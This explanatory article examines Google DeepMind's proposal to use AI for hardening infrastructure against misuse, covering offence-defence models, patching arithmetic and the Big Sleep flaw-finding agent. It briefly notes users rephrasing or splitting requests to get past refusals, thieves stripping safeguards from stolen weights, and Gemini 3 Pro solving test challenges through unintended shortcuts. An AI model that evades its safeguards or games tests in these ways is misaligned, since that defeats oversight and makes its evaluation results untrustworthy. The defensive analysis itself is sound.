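# Strengthening society's defences with AI: a part of Google DeepMind's plan against misuse

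## What Google DeepMind proposed

Societal hardening is the use of AI to make targets such as power grids, hospitals and the software they depend on harder to harm. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, proposed it in April 2025 under the name "societal readiness". The proposal is one part of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety & Security*, a long paper that sets out a plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental work. Google DeepMind (2025) described the plan as a starting point for conversations with the wider industry.

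The idea belongs to the chapter on misuse, which covers people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The chapter focuses on severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity.

Most of the chapter deals with preventing people from misusing dangerous capabilities. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They monitor its use, for instance using classifiers to detect attempts to extract a step in making a biological weapon. They give access to dangerous capabilities only to users who pass a review. They also secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because someone who steals a copy can remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

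These safeguards can fail. Users find phrasings that get past the refusals, or split one harmful request into many innocent ones. Another company may also release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, which no single developer can prevent. Google acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the rules it applies to its own models, that its safeguards protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection.

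Section 5.7 of the paper proposes ways to ensure that severe harm still takes a lot of resources and skill, even when an attacker has AI help. Defenders would use the same AI capabilities that create the risk to shift the offence-defence balance. This balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. The paper's leading example is a set of tools that rapidly repair critical infrastructure, built before AI systems become good at attacking it.

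### The life of a flaw

Suppose, for example, that a programmer adds code to a free library that opens medical images, and the code uses the image width given in the file without checking it. If that width is false, the program writes past the end of the memory it reserved for the image, and an attacker who prepares the file carefully can use this to run commands on the computer that opens it. A software flaw that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability, and a working method or program for using it is called an exploit.

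Nobody notices the flaw for six years. Then a security researcher finds it and reports it privately to the library's maintainer, the person who looks after the code, often unpaid, and decides which changes enter it. At this point the flaw is a zero-day, because there is no patch yet, meaning a change to the program that removes the vulnerability. The maintainer writes one, checks that ordinary images still open, and releases a new version. The flaw is now an n-day, because the patch is public but many computers still run the old code. One of them is in a hospital, which is the operator, the organisation that runs the software and has to install the patch. The hospital may have to wait for the manufacturer of its scanner to approve the update, and then find an hour when it can spare the machine.

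So the defenders have to find and repair the flaw before an attacker finds it. Once the patch is released, anyone can compare the old code with the new, see what changed and work out how to exploit the flaw. The hospital has to install the patch before someone does this.

Google has built AI systems for the first race, including Big Sleep, which looks for flaws, and CodeMender, which writes repairs. For the proposal to work, AI has to find flaws before attackers do and write correct repairs just as quickly, maintainers have to accept the repairs, and operators have to install them in time. A long enough delay at any of these steps leaves the hospital open to attack.

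### The seven interventions

Section 5.7 offers seven interventions as examples. Two are in biosecurity:

- Detect pandemics early and credibly. One route is to analyse public data, as EPIWATCH does, an Australian system that scans news and other open sources for signs of outbreaks. Another is metagenomic sequencing of wastewater, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known germ. Analysts then look for fragments whose numbers grow almost exponentially, as those of a spreading infection would.
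- Build a system through which people can report infections in their community and follow their own level of risk, with suitable precautions, without giving up their privacy.

Three are in cyber defence:

- Work with companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power utilities, to patch vulnerabilities.
- Develop hardened software systems.
- Improve anomaly detection, the software that watches for unusual activity and so reveals attacks, by reducing its false positives.

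And two are in what the paper calls info defence, against AI used for persuasion:

- Develop tools against scams. The example is SynthID, Google's technology for watermarking and identifying AI-generated content.
- Develop tools against misinformation, such as "community notes for the entire internet", after the feature on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts.

Of the seven items, the one on false positives looks the most modest and may be the easiest to underrate. Suppose a utility's network produces a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and the staff will soon stop reading them. If it wrongly flags only one in 100,000, it raises about ten a day, and the staff can look into each.

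The other entries range from partnering with a power utility, which is a single project, to developing hardened software systems, which could occupy a whole industry for decades. Some also fit the stated aim better than others. A scam can ruin a household, but that is far from significantly harming humanity, and the paper does not explain how scams would add up to harm on that scale. Both biosecurity tools are used only after people are infected, so they could limit an outbreak but would do little to make a pathogen harder to obtain or release.

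### What section 5.7 leaves out

The paper's section on strengthening society's defences is under 250 words long and gives no measure of success, budget or date. Under the proposal, the resources needed for severe harm should stay "relatively high", but the paper gives no baseline and no way to check whether they have. Elsewhere in the chapter, a model that passes a set level of capability triggers an assessment of how attackers could gain access to it and whether the safeguards hold. The paper sets no such level for hardening society's defences, and it doesn't define when those defences would be good enough.

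The largest gap is that the proposal does not assign this work to anyone. It lists actions (partner, develop, improve, build) without specifying who should take them. That would hardly matter for refusal training, which only the developer can do, but hardening depends on other people adopting the work. Google can write a patch for the medical image library, but it cannot make the maintainer accept it or the hospital install it. It also could not put community notes on the entire internet without the consent of a great many websites.

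The examples in section 5.7 are part of a research agenda, so it seems fair that they come without a delivery plan. But the section doesn't support any claim about how much hardening improves anyone's safety, which matters when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Where hardening would enter a safety case

Developers increasingly make that decision using a safety case. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, define this as a structured, evidence-based argument for why the risk from a safety-critical system is acceptable. Their template covers the easy situation, in which the developer argues that the model cannot meaningfully help with a cyberattack. Once a model can, the developer has to argue instead that the protections around it are adequate. Google DeepMind's paper calls this argument a safeguard safety case.

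The paper also describes how to test a developer's written safety argument. Testers identify the assumptions it rests on, for example that the classifiers detect anyone asking about a certain step in making a biological weapon, and try to find cases where an assumption fails. If they find one, the developer has to judge whether the argument still holds or whether further protections are needed.

In principle hardening has an obvious place in such an argument. Roughly:

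expected harm = number of attempts × chance of getting AI help × chance of success with that help × damage per success

Refusals, monitoring, access rules and weight security mainly affect the second factor, while hardening affects the third and fourth. If better patching makes half of AI-assisted attacks fail, expected harm falls by as much as if the developer had halved attackers' chance of getting help. Hardening also protects against attackers who use someone else's model, whom refusals by Google's model can't stop.

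The paper does not connect societal readiness to safety cases. Section 5.7 does not mention safety cases, and the next section, on testing, does not mention societal readiness. The testers probe three routes to the model: ordinary requests, the customer fine-tuning service, and theft of the weights. They do not check defences outside the model, such as whether a power utility has installed its patches. A developer who wanted to count societal hardening in a safety case would therefore have to invent the method. According to the paper, safety cases are extremely immature, and early ones will lean heavily on qualitative evidence.

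### How Google counts society's defences

Any such credit would appear in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the level for cyber if it gives enough uplift (how much an AI system adds to what a person could already do) with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), a trade-press article by Rijo from September, describes changes that match that version.

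When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards and adds a safety case. The framework lists factors this assessment could consider: how well the safeguards work, how likely and how serious misuse or a breach of the safeguards would be, how widely Google deploys the model, what comparable public models can do and how well protected they are, and how often people have attempted such misuse before. Society's defences are not on the list. The list is open-ended, and an assessor could consider them under the seriousness of misuse, but the framework doesn't require it. To describe the safeguards, Google refers readers to the misuse chapter of the 2025 paper, which includes section 5.7. But the framework's own examples all concern the model and its users: further safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak fixes, user verification,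 and rewards for people who report weaknesses.

Under the item about comparable public models, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk if a rival's model is already as capable and less protected. That can be correct for each release on its own, but the danger from the rival's model remains, and hardening society's defences is meant to address that danger.

The safety reports on individual models follow the same pattern, as far as they show one. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. It divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and asked one or two specialists per case what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If a phase costs c and AI can take over a share a of it at almost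 no expense, the new cost is about c(1 − a), and the sum over the phases gives the price of an attack with AI. Hardening would raise c, since a well-patched target costs more to break into. The report contains no such adjustment, and it does not mention society's defences in judging the risk. (Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cyber challenges but none of 13 longer ones that simulate complete attacks, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level.)

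Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has no heading about society's defences in its chapters on safeguards and misuse, though it may still give them some weight in passing. The closest measure is the Fairwind Program, which gave selected defenders the model first, as Kovacs reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (2026). Google lists the program under "Trusted Access", as a rule about who may use the model, though it could well count as hardening society's defences. Later that month Google introduced a newer model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) presented its cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art.

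The framework gives society's defences explicit weight only in its recommendations on how strongly developers should guard model weights against theft at each critical level. Those defences count as a reason to protect the model less in the cases of cyber and manipulation. For models at the cyber level, Google recommends Security Level 2+, the second of five levels devised by the research organisation RAND, plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It acknowledges that state actors might want to steal such a model, but judges stricter security probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society could respond to a theft by using automated cyber-defence and adapting. It makes a similar argument for models that can manipulate people on a large scale, saying that social defences are viable and the harm develops slowly.

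The reasoning is the opposite for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Defences against some of these are difficult to build, so a leak could be highly damaging. The recommended level is still 2+, because the people such a model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it.

In the cyber case, Google relies on the "potential" for automated defence, but the framework does not measure how far that defence has come. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, objects that the framework as a whole still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability, which would apply to this judgment too. Google says the recommended levels may change as its understanding of the risks changes. Both of its examples are reasons to lower them. Comparable public models may already have weaker security, or the benefits of releasing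 the weights openly may outweigh the risks. Google gives no example of a reason to raise the levels, such as evidence that hospitals and utilities install patches too slowly.

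## When a tool that helps both sides favours the defender

Google counts on automated cyber-defence to limit the damage if someone steals a model that is good at hacking. But the thief would have the model too, and a program that finds flaws in the medical image library is as useful to a criminal as to the library's maintainer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that building AI for defence may also speed up attacks, and may shift the balance between attack and defence unpredictably. The case for societal hardening therefore needs a reason why defenders would gain more than attackers from the same technology.

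For software, the argument runs like this:

1. AI finds flaws before attackers do.
2. AI and its users write and check repairs as fast as they find flaws.
3. Maintainers accept the repairs and release them.
4. Operators install the patches before attackers strike.
5. So severe harm stays costly, even for attackers who have AI.

The losses at each step compound. If each of the first four steps works for 80% of the flaws that reach it, only about 41% of flaws (0.8⁴) end in a patch that operators install in time. The conclusion is also broader than the premises. An attacker can get in without any software flaw if an employee gives a password to a convincing caller, and this could still happen if all four premises held.

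### Measuring the balance

The idea of an offence-defence balance comes from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's 1998 paper *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defined it as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent on its own forces. If it takes $3 million to beat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

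Hacking doesn't fit this neatly, because an attack can succeed partly, or by luck. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, therefore start from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The function shows how much an attacker would need to invest for a given level of success, and how well it would do if both sides invested equally. The balance may shift as both investments grow, even if their ratio stays the same. For example, an attacker investing $3 million might beat a defender investing $1 million, but one investing $6 million might fail against a defender investing $2 million. This matters for AI because automation in effect multiplies the effort of both sides.

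People also use the term for the damage attacks do, or for how easily one state can coerce another. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side the balance favours is "probably not so useful", since the goal is to shift it towards defence either way. That seems right as a guide to policy, but a developer about to release a tool still has to know whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

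### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for zero-days. A system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. A flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker, because the defender removes it. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker can expect to end up with

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, an effort of 100 on each side leaves the attacker 90 zero-days. At 500 each it has 250, at 900 it is back to 90, and at 1,000 it has none. More searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early on, the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker keeps nearly all of its finds. Later the defender has found most of what there is. A wall works in a similar way: one that covers half a border does little good,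 because the attacker walks round it, while one twice as long may stop the attacker altogether.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that discoveries grow in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws. The pattern still holds if the first two assumptions are relaxed, and it helps the defender if both sides use similar tools and so find similar flaws. The third assumption is harder to relax, because in the long run defenders win only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

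Not every conflict reaches the second phase. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. Some of its interceptors miss, and it probably cannot fill the sky with them, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through. Software looks more promising for the defender because the number of flaws in a program is finite.

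I think the weakest point is that the model treats a flaw as gone once a defender has found it.

For the hospital, the flaw is gone only when the new version is running on the scanner. The formula has no term for repair, acceptance or installation. It also assumes that defenders search at all. If D is zero, the attacker keeps every flaw it finds, however good the tools available to the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence.

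### When disclosure helps defenders

Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, so the argument depends on when publishing a weakness does more good than harm. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, this depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and have the skill to use it, and on whether defenders have a good remedy and how hard it is to spread.

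Software flaws do well on this test because attackers could often find them anyway, and programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, door by door. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's reliance on voices to recognise each other, which is even harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that lessons from software do not carry over to AI misuse in general.

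They may not apply to all software either. A scanner that needs its manufacturer's approval for each update is more like the master-key lock than a phone that updates itself overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework can account for this because it already includes how hard it is to distribute a fix, but their favourable conclusion then applies only to software that is easy to update.

AI can also increase the number of attackers who benefit from publication. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it. An AI system that turns a patch into a working exploit would add many less skilled people to that group.

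### A break-even point for patching

A simple model shows how much depends on installing patches in time. Take 1,000 flaws in widely used software. Attackers find a share *a* of them unaided. Defenders patch a share *p*, and a share *i* of systems installs each patch in time. Assume attackers learn of every flaw that defenders patch.

A patched flaw then exposes only the systems that lack the patch, a share of 1 − *i*. An unpatched flaw exposes every system, but only if attackers have found it, which has a probability of *a*. The average exposure per flaw is therefore

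*p*(1 − *i*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Without patching, exposure would be *a*. So patching lowers exposure only if 1 − *i* is less than *a*, that is, if *i* exceeds 1 − *a*. The share *p* affects the size of the change in exposure, but not whether patching helps or harms.

Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws, write sound repairs for 75% of those, and get maintainers to accept 80% of the repairs. Then *p* = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.48. The table gives the exposure per 1,000 flaws. An exposure of 300 is equivalent to 300 flaws that attackers can use on every system.

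| Share attackers find unaided (*a*) | Share of systems patched in time (*i*) | Exposure with patching | Exposure without patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 396 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 252 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 552 | 600 |

In the first row, patching does harm, and better flaw-finding would increase that harm. If *p* rose to 0.9, exposure would go from 396 to 480. With 80% of systems patched in time, the same improvement would cut exposure from 252 to 210. Progress on the first three premises therefore helps only if the fourth holds well enough.

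In the last row, AI has doubled the share of flaws that attackers find unaided. Patching is now better than not patching, even though half the systems install late, because attackers would have found most of those flaws anyway. But exposure is 552, up from 396 when attackers were weaker. Patching can be worthwhile even as everyone becomes less safe, so passing the break-even point doesn't show that severe harm remains hard to cause. To get exposure back to 300, defenders would have to patch 75% of all flaws, with 80% of systems installing in time. If only half the systems installed in time, exposure would be 500 even with a patch for every flaw.

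All these numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions behind them push in different directions:

- **Every patch gives its flaw away.** If attackers could work out only half of the flaws they did not already know, the break-even point at *a* = 0.3 would drop from 70% of systems to about 54%. AI that reads patches well would push it back up.
- **Attackers are as likely to find the flaws that defenders patch as the ones they miss.** With similar tools on both sides, the finds would overlap. If attackers would have found half of the patched flaws, the break-even point would be 50%, even with *a* still at 0.3 overall.
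- **Time plays no part.** Most late systems do install the patch eventually, whereas a flaw that only attackers know about can stay open for years. Leaving this out makes patching look worse than it is.
- **All systems and flaws count equally.** One unpatched power utility may matter more than thousands of unpatched laptops.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give a rough idea of *a* before AI. Both measured rediscovery, how often a second party independently finds a flaw that someone already knows. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, studied a private stock of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, looked at records of flaws in browsers and other widely used software and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year.

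Over one year, the break-even point would be about 94% of systems on the RAND estimate and 80% to 85% on the other. If the rates stayed constant, *a* would reach 0.3 after about six years on the first estimate and about two years on the second. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet, as attackers do, so the true rates may have been higher.

A low rate of overlap weakens the case for patching. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching does little to reduce the attackers' stock. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the RAND study the most sophisticated analysis up to 2019, and say that it supports Rescorla's argument but doesn't settle the question. In their own model, his conclusion holds when both sides search little, but not when they search a lot. Capable AI on both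 sides should raise the rate, which strengthens the case for patching, but it does so by making attackers more dangerous.

### Other ways to keep harm costly

Patching is only one way for society to protect itself. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for anything that reduces the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They divide it into three kinds:

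- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, for instance through a credible threat of prosecution.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, as patching does.
- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded. Hospitals can keep backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid.

All four premises concern defence. Even if operators install patches too late, severe harm might stay rare because the hospital's generators start and its staff can work from paper records.

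Bernardi and colleagues argue that society will need such measures because controlling access gets harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They also see an opportunity in the gap between the best models and those everyone can get. If defenders have the best models first, they can repair flaws before attackers obtain a model that finds them. The adaptation window is the time between defenders first getting access to a capability and attackers getting it.

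Society may adapt too slowly to use the head start. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that measures against smoking took decades after the harm was widely understood, and that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can respond. Some damage may also be irreversible. A head start is worth less where attack is inherently easier, as it may be in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker one.

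### The defender's dilemma

A defender has to protect every way in, while an attacker needs only one. Security specialists call this the defender's dilemma. If a company has 100 systems and each independently has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is 63%.

Google's *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma* says that AI already helps the company find and fix vulnerabilities in seconds, and that applying this at scale could protect schools, hospitals and power grids. It calls this a "once-in-a-generation moment to change the dynamics of cyberspace".

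Faster repair improves the defender's odds but doesn't necessarily reverse the dilemma. If AI raises each system's chance of holding from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of at least one failure among 100 systems falls from 63% to under 10%. But if AI also lets attackers try 1,000 systems instead of 100, the chance of at least one failure returns to 63%. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of phishing emails, yet up to 1,000 out of every million could still arrive.

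A real reversal is more plausible after the attacker has got in. To reach anything valuable, an intruder may have to get past several further defences, and being noticed at any of them can end the attack, so the attacker is now the one who must avoid mistakes. With ten such defences and an even chance of getting past each one unnoticed, one attack in 1,024 succeeds. If the attacker becomes a little faster relative to the defender and that chance rises to two in three, about one in 58 succeeds.

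*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) analyses this race in more detail and also finds that the risk of a breach is sensitive to the two sides' relative speed. It is hard to predict how AI will change their relative speed, since many tactics on both sides are already fast. Defenders can slow things down on purpose, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alerts.

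### What an attack costs

Google DeepMind has tried to measure one side of the balance, the cost of attacking. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from more than 20 countries. From these and other records of attacks they chose seven representative types:

- phishing
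- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages.

Next they looked for bottlenecks, the phases of an attack that take the most time, skill or money. Ten of Google's offensive security specialists estimated what it would cost, without AI, to repeat 13 historic attacks, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, and the WannaCry ransomware. The specialists estimated days of work and direct expenses, and the researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They counted any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

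Weaponisation, or preparing the malicious program, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. Exploitation, or breaking in, accounted for just under 10%. So if AI halved the cost of weaponisation, an average attack would become about 18% cheaper, while making exploitation free would save only about 10%. These are estimates by a few people at one company, and a single case can distort them. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the average cost of the final phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500.

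Finally, the researchers tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges that require the bottleneck skills. In each, the model had to hack a test system to find a hidden piece of text, using no more than 30 commands. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It did best at staying hidden, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or fell back on generic strategies. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities on their own.

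That result is now out of date. Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google gave the models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, so the scores measure the models' best performance, not their reliability. Gemini 3 Pro's failure on the longer simulations does not show what the newer Gemini 4 models can do.

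Solve rates also don't measure how much a model cuts the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to combine such results into a score for this, but they mostly report the share of challenges solved. They also suggest using the method in reverse, to measure how much a defence adds to the attacker's costs. For instance, if hardened software doubled the cost of weaponisation, an average attack would cost 36% more. The reversed method would give societal hardening the measure of success that Google DeepMind's proposal lacks, but the tests so far have covered only the attacker's side.

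## Finding flaws by reading code: Big Sleep

One way for AI to find software flaws before attackers do is fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. Another is to read the code, as a human auditor does. Someone who reads the medical image library's code, for example, may notice that it never checks the width given in the file. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built with Google's security research team Project Zero, reads code using a language-model agent, a language model that can use tools and act on the results over many steps.

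Language models were poor at finding flaws when they could only read code. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Pearce, Coskun and Stringhini, 2023) tested eight models on 228 pieces of code. The models gave different answers when asked again, and their reasoning was often wrong even when the answer was right. They also flagged flaws that programmers had already patched. Such a tool is of little use to maintainers, because they have to check every alarm.

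### Hypothesis, test, confirmation

Project Zero's solution was to let the model test its suspicions. Glazunov and Brand (2024) described a system called Project Naptime, so named because it might let the researchers take naps while it worked. It gives the model four tools:

- A code browser shows the source of any function and where else the program uses it.
- A Python environment does exact calculations and builds inputs.
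- A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it at a chosen line to show what is in memory.
- A reporter ends the run. The agent either gives up or claims success, and a separate controller then checks whether the program really crashed.

The researchers also compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which stops it as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Without this, a program may write a few bytes too far and keep running with no sign of an error.

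One example is a small program that reads a number, then a length, then a text of that length. It copies the text into a 32-byte space without checking that the text fits. GPT-4 read the functions one by one, suspected the copying step, and built an input consisting of the length 40 and 40 letters. This failed because the program took the 40 as its first number and read the first four letters as a length of over a billion characters. GPT-4 saw the error message, put another number in front and tried again. This time AddressSanitizer reported a write past the end of the space.

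Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several hypotheses in one run, but this proved inefficient. Naptime instead starts several independent runs, and the automatic check picks out any that succeed.

### What the 20-fold gain measured

Naptime raised scores on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, by up to 20 times. In the relevant tests, a model has to make a small program misbehave by overflowing its memory, or just make it crash. Meta had given each model the whole source file and asked for the answer without letting it reason first. The best score on the overflow tests that way was 0.05 out of 1, while GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime scored 1.00.

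Part of that gain came from extra attempts. Meta's figure was for one attempt, while Naptime needed ten to reach 1.00. When Glazunov and Brand gave GPT-4 Turbo 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt, it scored 0.20, so with equal attempts the gain was fivefold. On the crash tests, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76, but some of those programs had an easy, unintended crash. Without that crash, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55.

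The tests also left out a large part of the work on real software, which is deciding where to look and what an attacker could control. Each test program was small and certain to contain a flaw that an input could easily reach. In 2024, Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would matter to researchers' daily work.

### The first SQLite flaw

Variant analysis makes it easier to decide where to look. The researcher starts from a flaw that someone has already fixed and searches for similar ones that the fix missed. A programmer who forgot to check the width in one image format may have made the same mistake in another. Attackers do this too, and Project Zero kept seeing them exploit variants of patched flaws.

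In autumn 2024, Project Zero (2024) announced the first real vulnerability found by Big Sleep, formerly Naptime. It was in SQLite, a free database engine built into many programs. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, it gave the agent the programmer's description and the changed lines, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The agent was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time.

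One change concerned how SQLite handles conditions in a search. The agent suspected that SQLite would mishandle some conditions, and tried to adapt the test that came with the change. That test needed a module that was missing, so the agent substituted a built-in feature that generates a list of numbers. It wrote a search using this feature, and SQLite crashed.

SQLite numbers the columns of a table from 0 but uses −1 for the row's identifier. The code for the number list didn't allow for −1. When a search looked up a row by its identifier, the code wrote to position −2 of a seven-entry list, which is in the memory before the list begins. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for, and the flaw was only loosely related to the change it started from. After the crash, the agent explained the cause accurately.

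The developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report. No official release contained it yet, so it never reached ordinary users.

Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because of its configuration. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, tested SQLite without the number-list feature, and another set-up used an older version of the code. Project Zero then fuzzed the right version with AFL for 150 hours of processor time and still didn't find the flaw. But AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because SQLite rejects most of the inputs AFL generates. The team thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities as Big Sleep could at the time.

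### From a crash to an exploit

Big Sleep made SQLite crash. The team had given Big Sleep a version with extra checks for programmers, and one of these checks stopped the program when the position was out of range. The version that people install has no such check. When the researchers tested that version, the program kept running and overwrote part of a memory address it was about to use, which made the flaw a vulnerability. They called it likely exploitable but did not present a working exploit.

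Many crashes don't give an attacker control of the computer. Some only stop the program, which may let an attacker shut down a service but not run commands. Others depend on an input that no attacker could supply. A count of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how many ways an attacker could get in, and even a count of vulnerabilities may include some that nobody could use in practice.

### The second SQLite flaw

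In July 2025, Google reported that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite that was known only to attackers, who were about to use it. *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025) presented the discovery as a milestone for Big Sleep. The flaw, listed publicly as CVE-2025-6965, could corrupt memory in SQLite versions before 3.50.2.

Google said that its threat intelligence analysts, who track hacking groups, had found traces of attackers preparing to exploit a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. They passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

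Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues consisted of, so outsiders can't judge how much of the work the agent did. If the clues pointed only to SQLite, the agent found one flaw in a large, heavily tested program. If they included part of the attackers' code, it may only have had to work out which function that code would break. Outsiders also can't check whether an attack was imminent.

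Even by Google's own account, the attackers found this flaw first. The defenders caught up because someone was already watching the attackers, which is rarely possible.

### The record since then

Big Sleep's first batch of public reports followed in August 2025 and covered 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software such as the image tool ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg. Google said the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that an expert had checked each report before it went out. The company withheld the flaws' severity until fixes were available. Vlad Ionescu, whose start-up builds similar tools, called the project "legit" in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. FFmpeg's maintainers later clashed with Google over reports like these.

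The most detailed later figures concern V8, the Chrome engine that runs the code in web pages. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Big Sleep with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer made for such engines, from April to September 2026. Both check newly added code automatically. Fuzzilli usually starts on a change within hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day and has to write a working demonstration of any flaw it finds.

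| V8, April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Of these, "actionable" | 45 | 37 |

A report is actionable if it led to at least one fix and nobody marked it as a duplicate or as intended behaviour. Of the figures in the table, the count of actionable reports comes closest to confirmation by a person. Which tool looks better depends on the row. Big Sleep leads on all reports, partly because it found many faults in V8's configuration, which were real but had little effect on security. Fuzzilli leads on vulnerabilities, but one flaw can easily produce several reports if it crashes the program in slightly different ways. The two are nearly level on the last row. Groß did not compare the cost per flaw, because nobody had tuned either system for cost.

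The Chrome security team also built its own agent system in early 2026, using Gemini to search the rest of the browser. The system found one flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Chrome runs web pages in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few permissions, and this flaw would have let an attacker who had taken over that process read files on the computer. SecurityWeek reports a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for the flaw.

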